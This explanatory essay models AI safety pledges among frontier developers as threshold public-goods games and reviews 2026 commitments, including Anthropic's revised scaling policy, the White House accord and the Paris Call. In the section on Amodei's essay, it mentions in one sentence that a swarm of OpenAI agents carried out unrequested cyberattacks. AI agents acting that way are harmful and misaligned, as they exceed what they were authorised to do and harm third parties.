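# Threshold public goods on networks and AI safety pledges that need k of n developers

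## The threshold game and the argument from partner structure

A threshold public good is a benefit that everyone in a group receives, including non-contributors, if at least a minimum number of members contribute. Otherwise, nobody receives it. Biologists use threshold games to study group hunting, where the prey escapes unless enough predators encircle it. Economists use them to study how people pay for shared projects when nobody can force them to. Some AI safety commitments work similarly. One company's promise to test its models before release may do little for safety if its rivals release untested ones, but the same promise from most of the field could do a lot.

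Computer simulations of threshold games mostly find less cooperation when each player meets only a few fixed partners than when everyone mixes with everyone. This suggests that if frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable models, each deal mainly with a few partners, a safety pledge that needs many of them is less likely to succeed. This prediction relies heavily on one specific game, which this section describes first.

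### Six developers and a pledge that needs four

Suppose six developers are considering a pledge to keep each new model off the market until outside evaluators have tested it. With three signers or fewer, the pledge achieves nothing, because the other companies' untested models still set the industry's pace. With four or more, it produces its full benefit. This is a k-of-n pledge, which is meant to produce its benefit, or to bind its signers, only when at least k of the n developers sign. Here n is 6 and k is 4. The example is invented and simpler than any real pledge.

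Each signer bears a cost c, which covers the delay and the testing. Once four have signed, each of the six developers receives a benefit r, the value it places on a lower risk of a serious accident. The benefit rule is the function that turns the number of contributors into each player's benefit, and in this game it is a step from zero to r. Many real benefits rise along an S-shaped curve instead. *Weak selection helps cheap but harms expensive cooperation in spatial threshold dilemmas* (Czárán and Scheuring, 2025) treats the step as the limiting case of such curves and cites earlier work in which the step and the curves gave qualitatively the same results.

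The benefit is a public good because the developers cannot exclude anyone from it and one developer's enjoyment of it leaves no less for the others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* sorts the features that definitions of public goods emphasise into three main families: these two, and supplying one more consumer at no extra cost. The entry also separates goods people produce by giving up resources from goods they produce by holding back, as when firms limit pollution. A testing pledge mostly fits the second kind.

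Free riding means enjoying such a good without contributing to it. If four developers sign and two stay out, the two are free riders. The same incentive can also stop the good from appearing, because each developer waits for the others and too few sign.

With r = 1 and c = 0.2, the cost-to-benefit ratio α = c/r is 0.2. Each developer's payoff depends on how many of the other five sign.

| Others who sign | Payoff from signing | Payoff from staying out | Gain from signing |
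|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 or 2 | −0.2 | 0 | −0.2 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0 | +0.8 |
| 4 or 5 | 0.8 | 1 | −0.2 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the others do. This game differs in the middle row, where a developer that expects exactly three others to sign does much better by signing too. Such a player is pivotal, meaning that its own contribution decides whether the group reaches the threshold.

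### When signing pays

A developer usually has to decide without knowing what the others will do. Suppose that each of the others signs with probability x, independently. If fewer than k−1 of them sign, one more signature costs c and changes nothing. If k or more sign, the benefit arrives anyway, and the extra signature again only costs c. Signing earns something only when exactly k−1 others sign. So a developer that cares about its expected payoff signs when r times the chance of being pivotal exceeds c, and it is indifferent when the two are equal:

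r · C(n−1, k−1) · x^(k−1) · (1−x)^(n−k) = c

C(n−1, k−1) is the number of ways to pick k−1 developers out of n−1. The next factor is the chance that they all sign, and the last is the chance that the rest stay out. With six developers and a threshold of four, there are ten ways to pick three of the other five, so the condition becomes 10·x³·(1−x)² = 0.2.

The game goes back to Palfrey and Rosenthal's *Participation and the Provision of Discrete Public Goods* (1984). McBride (2003) credits them with first modeling collective action as voluntary contributions to a good that is provided either in full or not at all. They looked for Nash equilibria, combinations of choices in which no player gains by changing only their own, in two versions of the game: one in which contributors lose their contributions if the group falls short, and one in which they get them back. The refund version resembles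 a pledge with a binding clause, which puts the pledge into force only once k developers have signed. The formula above applies to the version without refunds.

Bach, Helvik and Christiansen (2006), in *The evolution of n-player cooperation*, gave the game its evolutionary form, with group foraging as their example. They call it an n-player Prisoner's Dilemma, which is loose, for the reason just given. A large population is repeatedly sorted at random into groups of n, and x is the share of the population that contributes. This share grows when contributors earn more on average than non-contributors and shrinks when they earn less. In the standard equation, the replicator dynamics, the rate of change of x is x(1−x) times the difference in average payoff. Here that difference is r times the chance of being pivotal, minus c.

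For six named companies, x is more naturally read as each company's probability of signing. But the evolutionary reading also describes how x changes, which we need to know to tell which solutions of the equation would last. Peña, Lehmann and Nöldeke (2013) point out in *Gains from switching and evolutionary stability in multi-player matrix games* that the same analysis applies to a probability that players gradually adjust, so the choice of reading matters little.

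### A tipping point and a mixed state

The chance of being pivotal is zero when nobody else signs and when everybody else does. In between, it rises to a single peak, which Nöldeke and Peña (2020), in *Group size and collective action in a binary contribution game*, locate at x = (k−1)/(n−1). For the six developers, the peak is at x = 3/5 and its height is about 0.35. If α is below that height, the equation has two solutions, one on each side of the peak. At α = 0.2, they are about 0.37 and 0.80.

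When x is below 0.37, a developer is too unlikely to be pivotal for signing to be worthwhile. If each of the others signs with probability 0.2, for instance, exactly three of the five sign only about 5% of the time. Developers gradually stop signing, which makes a pivotal signature even less likely, until nobody signs. Between 0.37 and 0.80, the chance of being pivotal is above 0.2, so signing is worthwhile and x rises. Above 0.80, the chance falls below 0.2 again because four others have probably signed already, and some developers do better by free-riding. The lower solution is therefore a tipping point, and the upper one is a stable mixed state to which the group returns after a small disturbance in either direction.

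Having no signers is also stable, because a lone signer loses 0.2 and gains nothing. As *Ancestral social environments plus nonlinear benefits can explain cooperation in human societies* puts it, cooperators "can persist but cannot invade". A pledge of this sort can hold up once it has enough support, but something other than the payoffs has to get it past the tipping point.

In the mixed state, an average of 4.8 developers sign, which is above the threshold of four. But the number varies from one occasion to the next, and at least four sign only about 91% of the time. The pledge fails the other 9% of the time purely by chance. The average payoff is about 0.74 per developer, less than the 0.8 each would get if all six signed.

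In theory, there are better arrangements. If four particular developers sign and the other two stay out, the pledge always works. None of the four wants to leave, because each is pivotal, and neither of the other two wants to join. Palfrey and Rosenthal showed that having exactly the efficient number contribute is an equilibrium. With six developers, there are fifteen such arrangements, each with an average payoff of about 0.87. The payoffs don't determine which two developers get to stay out. Nöldeke and Peña set these asymmetric equilibria aside by assuming that players have no way to sort themselves into roles. They concede that this assumption makes an already stark model more so, and that it fails when the same players meet repeatedly and can react to each other's earlier choices.

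As the cost rises relative to the benefit, the tipping point and the mixed state move towards each other.

| α | Tipping point | Mixed state | Chance that at least four sign in the mixed state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.88 | 97% |
| 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.80 | 91% |
| 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.71 | 76% |
| about 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 54% |

They meet at about 0.35, and above that value the equation has no solution. This is the critical ratio, the highest α at which some cooperation survives. Just below it, the pledge still reaches four signers more than half the time, but just above it, the only stable outcome is that nobody signs. Bach and colleagues found this abrupt loss of cooperation in the three-player version of the game.

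The loss is also hard to reverse. De Jaegher (2020) explains in *High thresholds encouraging the evolution of cooperation in threshold public-good games* that a small rise in costs near the critical ratio can tip a group into universal defection, and that lowering the costs again does not restore cooperation because the group is now below the tipping point. If the example carried over to real developers, a pledge running close to its critical ratio could look healthy until it collapsed.

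Nöldeke and Peña proved that if the threshold stays fixed at any number above one while the group grows, the chance of success in the mixed state falls. If the number of developers rises from six to ten, with four signers still required and α still at 0.2, each developer signs with a probability of only about 0.46, and the chance that the pledge reaches its threshold falls from 91% to about 76%. With more companies available to do the same job, each relies a little more on the others.

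### When the pledge needs everyone

The incentives are different when a pledge needs all six developers. If the other five sign, the sixth is certain to be pivotal. It earns 0.8 by signing and nothing by staying out, because the pledge then fails. Universal signing is therefore stable, and no developer can free ride. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story in which hunters can catch a stag only by working together, while each can catch a hare alone. Hunting the stag is the best choice only for a hunter who trusts the others to do the same.

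Peña and colleagues give a rule that uses only the signs of the gain from signing when 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 others sign. For the four-of-six pledge, the signs are minus, minus, minus, plus, minus, minus. The first minus means that universal refusal is stable, and the last means that universal signing is unstable. The number of resting points between these two states equals the number of sign changes or is smaller by an even number, so the two sign changes here allow either two resting points or none. For the six-of-six pledge, the signs are five minuses and then a plus. Universal refusal is still stable, but now universal signing is too. The single sign change gives exactly one resting point between them, which is a tipping point, so no mixed state is stable.

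De Jaegher's formula puts that tipping point at α raised to the power 1/(n−1). For a pledge that needs all six developers, at α = 0.2, this is about 0.72, roughly double the 0.37 for the pledge that needs four. De Jaegher treats every starting point as equally likely, so the chance that cooperation takes hold is the distance between the tipping point and 1. That is 63% for the four-of-six pledge and only 28% for the six-of-six pledge. The equal-likelihood assumption is hard to defend for real companies, because their opening positions are hardly random, but the direction is clear enough. Unanimity is harder to reach, but once developers reach it, the pledge works every time, compared with 91% of the time for the four-of-six pledge.

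A unanimous pledge also tolerates much higher costs. Universal signing stays stable at any α below 1, compared with a limit of about 0.35 when four must sign. De Jaegher's more surprising result is that the critical ratio follows a U-shape as the threshold rises. For six developers, it is about 0.41 when two must sign, falls to its lowest value of about 0.35 when three or four must, and rises to 0.41 when five must and 1 when all six must. This is because a developer is most likely to be pivotal when nearly all or nearly none of the others sign, which is when meeting a very high or very low threshold depends on one signature.

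### From random groups to fixed partners

Everything so far assumes a well-mixed population, in which groups form at random from all players, so every player is equally likely to meet contributors. *When selection pays* (2024) notes that such a population amounts to a complete graph, a network in which every player is linked to every other.

Most networks have far fewer links. When each player meets only a fixed few others, the pattern of who meets whom is called the partner structure. Clustering is the extent to which a player's partners are also partners of one another. Six developers in a ring, each dealing only with the two beside it, have no clustering. If they instead form two separate groups of three, with everyone in a group dealing with the other two, the network has the maximum clustering.

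Mikkelsen and Bach (2016), in *Threshold games and cooperation on multiplayer graphs*, describe a threshold game on such a network. Each player forms a group with its immediate neighbours, and the group produces its benefit if enough of its members contribute. Each player therefore takes part in the group centred on itself and in those centred on its neighbours. Here N is the size of one group and M is the number of contributors it needs, while n and k are the corresponding figures for the whole field.

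A network model also needs an updating rule, which specifies how players change their behaviour after seeing payoffs. In Mikkelsen and Bach's model, each player starts with some probability of contributing. After every round, the player compares the average earnings of the contributors and non-contributors it met, and shifts its probability towards whichever did better. In a well-mixed population, each player's comparison covers everyone. On a network, two players can see different evidence, since one may have met mostly contributors and the other hardly any.

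*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) has already placed AI developers in this kind of setting. It studies safety in a race to build AI, and compares developers on a square lattice, where each interacts with its four neighbours, with developers in a well-mixed population. Its model has no pledge, but it is a precedent for treating developers as players who respond to a few others.

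### The argument

With these pieces in place, the case for expecting partner structure to hurt a joint safety pledge has four premises.

1. The pledge has a step benefit rule: developers gain nothing from it until k of them have signed, and they gain the full benefit from then on.
2. Each developer's payoff comes from small groups made up of itself and its partners.
3. Developers move towards whatever pays among those they observe.
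4. In games that fit the first three premises, partner structure lowers cooperation compared with a well-mixed population.

Conclusion: partner structure among frontier AI developers lowers the chance that they will make a joint commitment that needs k of n.

The first premise produces the two stable outcomes and the tipping point between them. If each extra signer added the same amount of safety, a developer's gain from signing would not depend on how many others signed, and the group would have no threshold to reach. The second premise replaces the single count of signers across the field with a separate count for each small group. The third premise accounts for how developers' choices change over time. The simulations would not describe a developer that worked out the best joint outcome and negotiated its way there, because it would not be following this kind of updating rule.

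The fourth premise is a generalisation from simulations, including Mikkelsen and Bach's, in which most of the network structures tested reduced cooperation. The word "lowers" leaves the size of the effect open, and "most" allows for exceptions. The argument is therefore inductive, and even if all four premises hold, its conclusion is only as probable as the inference from simulated players to six or so real companies.

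The size of the effect would depend on how a pledge's α compares with the critical ratio. Suppose, for illustration, that partner structure lowered the critical ratio for the six developers from about 0.35 to 0.25. A pledge with α at 0.2 would keep a mixed state. One with α at 0.3 would end with no signers, although in a well-mixed field it would have had four signers about 76% of the time. A pledge with α at 0.4 would fail in either case. If the argument is right, partner structure therefore matters most for pledges with intermediate α, which can survive when every developer deals with every other but not when each deals with only a few fixed partners.

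## Which AI safety pledges have depended on how many others join

The argument starts from a pledge that has no effect until k developers sign it. If slowing down does no good until most developers do it, a pledge to slow down has such a threshold even if its text doesn't state one. But the text determines what signers must do if too few others join, and therefore how risky it is to sign.

AI safety commitments fall into four kinds, according to how they depend on the number of others who join. In an unconditional joint statement, several parties sign the same text, and each signature stands however many others sign. In a promise conditional on unspecified others, a party offers to act if others do, without saying how many. A pledge with a stated k takes effect once k parties have joined, with k written into the text. A unanimous pledge takes effect only when everyone has joined.

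In the earlier example with six developers, the testing pledge does no good unless at least four of them join. What the signers must do depends heavily on the pledge's wording.

| Wording of the pledge | If three sign | If five sign |
|---|---|---|
| Unconditional joint statement | Three pay the cost, and no benefit appears | Five pay the cost, and the benefit appears |
| Conditional on unspecified others | Nobody can tell who owes what | Nobody can tell who owes what |
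| Takes effect at four signers | Nobody owes anything | Five pay the cost, and the benefit appears |
| Takes effect at six signers | Nobody owes anything | Nobody owes anything, although four would have been enough |

Frontier developers made several safety commitments in 2026. None of those made public by early December appears to require a minimum number of developers to join. Most were unconditional joint statements with mild terms. The more demanding commitments depended on other companies, but the developers were vague about how.

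### The end of Anthropic's unilateral pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. This commitment applied regardless of what OpenAI or Google did.

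Anthropic dropped the promise in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to "a collective action problem". The overall level of catastrophic risk depends on several developers, but the old policy had bound Anthropic "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this had not happened yet, but thought it likely enough to prepare for. *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, as saying at the time that stopping alone "wouldn't actually help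 anyone".

This is close to the position of a lone contributor in a threshold game, but Anthropic's claim is stronger. In the game, a lone signer loses 0.2 and the other five developers' payoffs don't change. Anthropic claims that a lone pause could leave the world less safe than no pause, so the public benefit of a single signature could be negative. A developer that believes this and cares about the lost safety would need more confidence that others will join than the earlier calculations suggest.

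The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers think Anthropic broke its commitments with the change, and that some now consider all safety commitments by AI labs worthless. If that view is also common inside rival companies, people there will find every later offer harder to believe.

Three other developers moved in the same direction. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that has long campaigned for strong action on AI risk, published grades for nine AI companies, the best of which was Anthropic's C+. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that the institute's seven outside reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or eliminated earlier commitments to pause if their systems approached specified danger thresholds. The reviewers called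 this "moving the goalposts", though several of them share the institute's concerns, which may have influenced their language and their grades. In Anthropic's case, at least, the retreat is clear from the company's own policy.

The threshold game predicts that lone contributors will stop contributing, and the four retreats fit that prediction. They also fit a simpler explanation: a promise to pause requires little sacrifice while the danger is distant and a great deal once models get near it. The evidence doesn't show which explanation is right. Anthropic's stated reason supports the first, but a company has an obvious interest in giving that reason.

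### Promises that wait for others

Version 3.0 replaces the old promise with an appendix of commitments related to competitors. Two of them could require Anthropic to delay its models. Both concern "highly capable" models, a category Anthropic provisionally ties to the ability to compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one year.

The first applies when Anthropic has such a model, or will soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. Anthropic would then delay as needed until it could make a strong case that catastrophic risk was contained, but only while it believed it had a significant lead. The second applies when Anthropic has strong evidence that "all competitors" who have such a model, or will soon, can make strong arguments that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic would then match or exceed their standard, and delay until it could. A third commitment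 covers a single competitor adopting a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost. Anthropic promises a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily a delay.

The "all competitors" clause is the closest any developer has publicly come to a unanimity condition. Oddly, Anthropic would have a duty to delay if it had no rivals close behind, or if every close rival behaved well, but not in the many cases in between. Suppose Anthropic has four rivals near the frontier, and three of them can make a strong safety case while the fourth cannot. The first commitment does not apply because Anthropic is not alone in the lead, and the second does not apply because one rival falls short. The list of competitors is also open, so a new company that reached the frontier with poor safeguards would release Anthropic from the clause. Under a pledge that needed four of six developers, one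 careless company could not release anyone.

If every developer adopted the same clause, they could all comply with it either by being cautious or by neglecting safety while each waited for evidence that the rest had already acted. Anthropic calls these commitments "necessarily high-level and limited" and expects that it will often lack the information to know whether they apply. Its version list shows three further versions of the policy between April and the end of May.

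On 4 June, Anthropic made a broader offer in a blog post by Marina Favaro and co-founder Jack Clark, who warned that AI systems might soon design and train their own successors. As Nolan reports, the company supported a pause if "multiple well-resourced labs at or near the frontier" in more than one country agreed to stop on the same terms. The promise did not specify which labs had to join, and "multiple" could mean two or seven, so readers at other companies could not tell from the post whether their own agreement would be pivotal.

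Unlike the February clause, which depends on evidence that competitors already have strong safety measures, the June offer depends on their agreement. Several companies could agree at the same moment, so none would have to go first.

### Statements that bind each signer separately

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the largest statement of the year, was published in July and signed by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, including Amodei, Kaplan, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Google DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg. They "request that the U.S. government support an international effort" to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI development deliberately. The signers asked for the ability to slow down but did not commit themselves or their employers to using it. The reason given in the text is that each company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow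 down alone.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that OpenAI had helped shape the petition's wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. A petition of this kind has no obvious threshold, because each additional signature adds a little weight to the request. One signer, John Schulman of Thinking Machines, hoped that labs would go further and voluntarily start designing coordination mechanisms before the government got involved.

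It was also one of several competing texts. *Converging Concerns, Diverging Approaches* (Pielemeier, 2026) compares it with three letters from September and October about independent evaluation and human rights. Relatively few people signed more than one of the four, which Pielemeier reads as a sign of poor coordination across the field. Pielemeier's organisation helped run the project behind one of the letters, so the paper is partly a case for more of the organisation's kind of work, but the small overlap is still informative. When support is split among several texts, it may never reach a critical number on any of them.

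The heads of the companies went further on 12 September. That morning, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must improve their models more slowly. Amodei's two main reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had recently carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for, in the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident. Pacing, in Amodei's sense, means that companies take enough time to make their models safe and that outside evaluators confirm it. It does not mean halting training.

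The essay divides the work into three steps, and the condition attached to each is different.

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic committed to this unilaterally and at once.
2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei describes this as industry-wide, and notes that parts of it raise legal difficulties and need government support.
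3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic promised unconditionally to let evaluators in, but the slowdown comes in the second and third steps, which depend on others. Amodei did not say how many companies the second step would need. "Industry-wide" could mean an agreement among most of them or all of them.

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that three rivals endorsed the essay within nine hours. Elon Musk of SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) wrote that "Dario is right". Altman agreed "that we need to pace the frontier". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought the direction was correct, though "the details need working through". None of the three promised to slow down by any amount. Berkowitz wondered whether the four would even agree on what "slow" and oversight mean.

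ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Altman called the first step, embedded evaluators, a "great idea" and said that OpenAI would follow suit. He added that the company did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety.

Matching can produce a joint commitment without anyone signing a joint text. Suppose that one of six developers acts unconditionally, a second acts once one other has, a third once two others have, and so on up to the sixth. All six end up acting. But if the third developer waits for three others instead, only the first two act, so a slightly higher requirement from a single developer can reduce participation from six to two. On embedded evaluators, the chain publicly reached two developers within days. Nobody outside the other companies knows whether they were waiting, or for what.

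Just over two weeks later, on 29 September, all the main US developers signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" after a meeting with President Trump. The signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball describes a four-point plan under which companies monitor the capabilities and alignment of their models, submit to independent assessment and have a board-level committee review reports on their controls. Trump published the document as "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence" (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*).

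The White House announced no enforcement mechanism. Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and praised the companies' self-policing, and Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called it "a start". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The plan deals with controls and audits. The points that Duball describes do not include the pace of development, which four of the signers' leaders had just agreed was too fast.

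All six invited companies signed this pledge, but that is weak evidence of how developers behave near a threshold. The terms required little of them, the president was the host, and a company that refused would have stood out. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that any company's signature depended on the other five.

### Who signed in Paris and who stayed out

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November, at a meeting hosted by President Macron of France. The text, published in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), is in places more specific than the White House plan. Developers commit to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to build "fail-safe mechanisms to shut down model operations within their control", including during training. They also commit to support independent evaluation, but only "where appropriate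 and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing practices. No clause depends on how many companies sign. The French group CeSIA complained that the declaration is too weak, and Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, notes that it sets no shared limits on risk.

Governments do not agree on who signed. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries, four civil society groups and ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral AI. The Dutch list, from a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, for a total of nine countries, and omits Japan's Sakana AI, leaving nine companies. Canada described the declaration as open to new endorsements, which may explain the added countries but not the missing company. The texts also differ. Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety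 and security* (2026) and the Dutch version include verification among the urgent priorities, but the Canadian version does not. These discrepancies matter little for a voluntary declaration, but they would make it unclear whether a pledge that took effect at a certain number of signers was in force.

Stanciuc reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta stayed out, although the US Treasury Secretary took part in the discussions. Neither list includes xAI or any Chinese developer. The table compares the companies' positions over the autumn.

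| Company | Leader endorsed pacing, 12 September | White House, 29 September | Paris, 9 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | No |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | No |
| Meta | No | Yes | No |
| Nvidia | No | Yes | No |
| Microsoft | No | No | Yes |
| Mistral AI | No | No | Yes |

Only two of the six White House signers, Anthropic and OpenAI, also signed the Paris Call. If it had needed four of those six to take effect, it would have failed. Because it had no such threshold, Anthropic and OpenAI are still bound by their promises even though Google did not sign. This makes the Paris Call less likely to collapse than a pledge with a threshold, but probably also weaker in content, since companies that will be bound whatever their rivals do have good reason to insist on phrases like "where appropriate".

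### The one proposal with a number

The clearest k-of-n pledge design in 2026 was for employees. In May, a writer on an online forum suggested that researchers pledge to stop working on AI capabilities for some months, with the pledge taking effect only once a minimum number of researchers at each frontier lab had signed. The provisional list of labs was OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta AI, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. A website would show the number of signers at each lab, without naming the labs, so that signers could see how close the pledge was to taking effect. The proposal had a binding clause, which none of the companies' joint statements had.

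It did not have an actual figure. The author wanted to survey researchers first about what conditions they would accept, and was looking for someone else to run the project. Those who walked out could lose their jobs, and some foreign employees in the United States would then have 60 days to find a new visa sponsor.

The proposal needed only some minimum number of researchers within each lab, but all seven labs had to reach their minimum, so a single reluctant lab could block the plan. If, for illustration, each lab had an independent 90% chance of reaching its minimum, all seven would do so only about 48% of the time. If the plan needed any five of the seven, it would go ahead about 97% of the time.

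However, a lower requirement can limit how long a pause lasts. One reader of the proposal estimated that the labs least likely to take part were only two to five months behind the leaders. If so, they would catch up within a few months of a stoppage at the leading labs, and a year-long pause would need researchers at the trailing labs too. The number of labs a pledge needs therefore depends on which labs join and how long the pause is meant to last, so a single k is not enough to specify the requirement.

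### Whether the conditional offers are sincere

Critics have doubted Anthropic's offers from the start. Nolan notes that the June post appeared a week after the company filed confidential papers for a stock market listing, and that some observers suspected it of stirring up hype. Nolan also thought it unlikely that the leading labs would agree on a coordinated pause, with three of them heading for listings. A company gives up nothing by making a conditional offer if it expects that the condition will never be met. Anthropic had also withdrawn a firmer promise just over three months earlier.

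On the night of 12 September, David Sacks, a former Trump official who has accused Anthropic of using safety to capture its regulators, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down before any law made them. In a post that Berkowitz quotes, Sacks wrote that if they did not, people would know that their call for pacing was "just another bid for regulatory capture" or an election-season trick.

The dispute is about which game the developers are playing. Axios called their position a prisoner's dilemma. Taken literally, that means a developer would keep racing even if every rival slowed down, so its promise to slow down once they do is not credible. Anthropic's offer makes sense only if the company prefers slowing down with the others to racing ahead of them, as in the stag hunt. Sacks's test cannot distinguish these two cases, because a developer that would join a general slowdown but thinks a lone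 one useless won't slow down alone, and neither will a developer that doesn't intend to slow down at all.

Some of the companies' actions are slightly better evidence than their statements of whether they would slow model development. Anthropic promised access to evaluators before any rival had, and Altman said that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. But this evidence is still weak, because a company could do both without slowing development.

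A precise offer would be better evidence. A developer could publish the number of companies it requires, say which ones count, and let an outside body judge whether those companies have complied. A developer that was bluffing would then risk having to keep its pledge. Anthropic's February clause comes closest so far, but Anthropic itself would judge whether the evidence about its competitors was strong enough.

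## What simulations on networks found

None of the commitments developers made in 2026 required a set number of signers to take effect, so they don't directly test whether having only a few fixed partners makes a pledge with that condition harder to reach. The main evidence comes from simulations, and those by Mikkelsen and Bach fit the argument best. They varied who played with whom in the threshold game described earlier. Most of the networks lowered cooperation, but the number of partners seems to matter less than whether those partners also play with one another. It is also doubtful that results from 300 simulated players apply to six companies.

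### How the simulation works

The simulated population has 300 players. Mikkelsen and Bach chose this size after finding that populations of 200 and 600 behaved indistinguishably. Each player has its own probability of contributing, x, which starts at a random value between 0 and 1. Each round has five steps.

1. Every player decides whether to contribute, using its current probability. The decision holds for the whole round.
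2. The players form 300 groups. On a network, each player forms one with its N−1 neighbours, and so takes part in N groups.
3. In every group with at least M contributors, all members receive r. Each contributor pays c in each of its groups, whether or not the group succeeds.
4. Each player looks back at everyone it met during the round and works out the average payoff per group of the contributors, f_C, and of the non-contributors, f_D.
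5. The player changes its x by 0.01 · x(1−x)(f_C − f_D).

If a player with x = 0.5 sees contributors earning 0.6 on average and non-contributors earning 0.4, its probability of contributing rises by 0.01 × 0.25 × 0.2, from 0.5 to 0.5005. Players therefore learn slowly, and a run lasts 100,000 rounds.

These players know a lot about their contacts. The averages in step 4 include what the contacts earned in groups the observing player did not belong to, whereas companies can rarely see in such detail what their rivals gained from a safety measure. But a player never calculates what it would have earned by choosing differently, which matters a great deal for a field of six.

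### Which networks lowered cooperation

Mikkelsen and Bach compared five population structures, mainly by critical ratio. In the simulations, they took this to be the ratio at which the average number of contributors per group falls to a tenth of M.

| Population structure | Who is in a group | Critical ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Fully mixed | N players at random from all 300, new in every round | The baseline |
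| Random regular network | A player and N−1 fixed partners from anywhere in the population | Same as the baseline for part of the range of N |
| Ring, short links only | A player and its N−1 nearest neighbours on a circle | Lower |
| Ring with long-range links | As above, but with one or two partners on the opposite side | Rises as the links become less local |
| Synthetic social network | A player and its partners, whose number varies from player to player | Varies, mainly with average group size |

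Players in the fully mixed population still meet in groups of N, not in one group of 300, so the comparison is between, say, seven strangers and seven regular partners.

On a random network, a player keeps the same few partners for all 100,000 rounds, yet for some group sizes cooperation survives costs just as high as under full mixing. So having few fixed partners is not enough to lower cooperation. The critical ratio falls when links are local, so that a player's partners are mostly partners of one another. The fourth premise of the argument should therefore be narrowed to the claim that clustered partnerships lower cooperation. Six developers with three partners each could be clustered or not, depending on who partners with whom.

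These comparisons between regular networks, in which every player has the same number of partners, all used a threshold of two. That is low for a group of seven, and much lower than the threshold for a pledge that needs four of six developers.

The synthetic social networks are closer to real ones. A program builds each network by adding one player at a time and linking it to a few random contacts and to some of those contacts' partners. These networks have high clustering, and some players have many more partners than others. A fixed threshold would exceed the size of many groups, so Mikkelsen and Bach set the threshold M as a fraction of each group's size. The critical ratio varied widely across these networks, but most of the variation came from average group size, not clustering.

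Network structure also mattered when Mikkelsen and Bach changed the updating rule. They added random errors to step 5, so that players sometimes moved towards the worse choice. The gap between two network types persisted until the errors were so large that costs and benefits no longer influenced behaviour. The check covered only two networks and three values of α, but it makes it less likely that the result depends on players never making mistakes.

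Their appeal to earlier work is weaker. They cite *Dynamics of N-person snowdrift games in structured populations* (2012), the source of their rule for forming groups, as further evidence that structure makes the mixed state less stable. But that paper's abstract reports that homogeneous networks, where players have similar numbers of partners, improve the chances of coordinating on stable cooperation. Both could be true, because a network might make the mixed state easier to reach and also easier to lose, but the paper is at best mixed support for the claim that structure hurts cooperation.

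### How chance ends cooperation

Below the critical ratio, a tipping point separates the mixed state from universal defection. The well-mixed formula treats the share of contributors as a smooth quantity. In a simulation, each player either contributes or doesn't, so in the mixed state some groups get more contributors than expected and others get fewer. Players who see too many failed groups learn that contributors did badly and become less likely to contribute. A long enough run of bad luck pushes the share of contributors below the tipping point, and the payoffs then drive it to zero.

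The population can leave the mixed state by chance but cannot return to it that way. If nobody contributes, every group has zero contributors in every round, so no lucky run can restart contributions.

Cooperation is most at risk near the critical ratio, where a smaller chance fall in cooperation takes the population below the tipping point. In the six-developer example, the mixed state and the tipping point are 0.43 apart when α is 0.2 but only 0.23 apart when α is 0.3. A population may therefore lose cooperation at values of α that are safe according to the formula, and more chance variation lowers the critical ratio further.

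Mikkelsen and Bach's results on group size are the best evidence for this account. With a threshold of two, the formula predicts that the critical ratio levels off at about 0.37 as groups grow, but in the simulations it kept falling. Chance could explain the difference. At α = 0.2, a group in the mixed state falls short of two contributors about 9% of the time if it has four members, about 16% if it has six, and about 20% if it has nine. When the threshold instead grows in proportion to the group, the same calculation predicts rarer failures in large groups, and the simulations showed no extra breakdown there.

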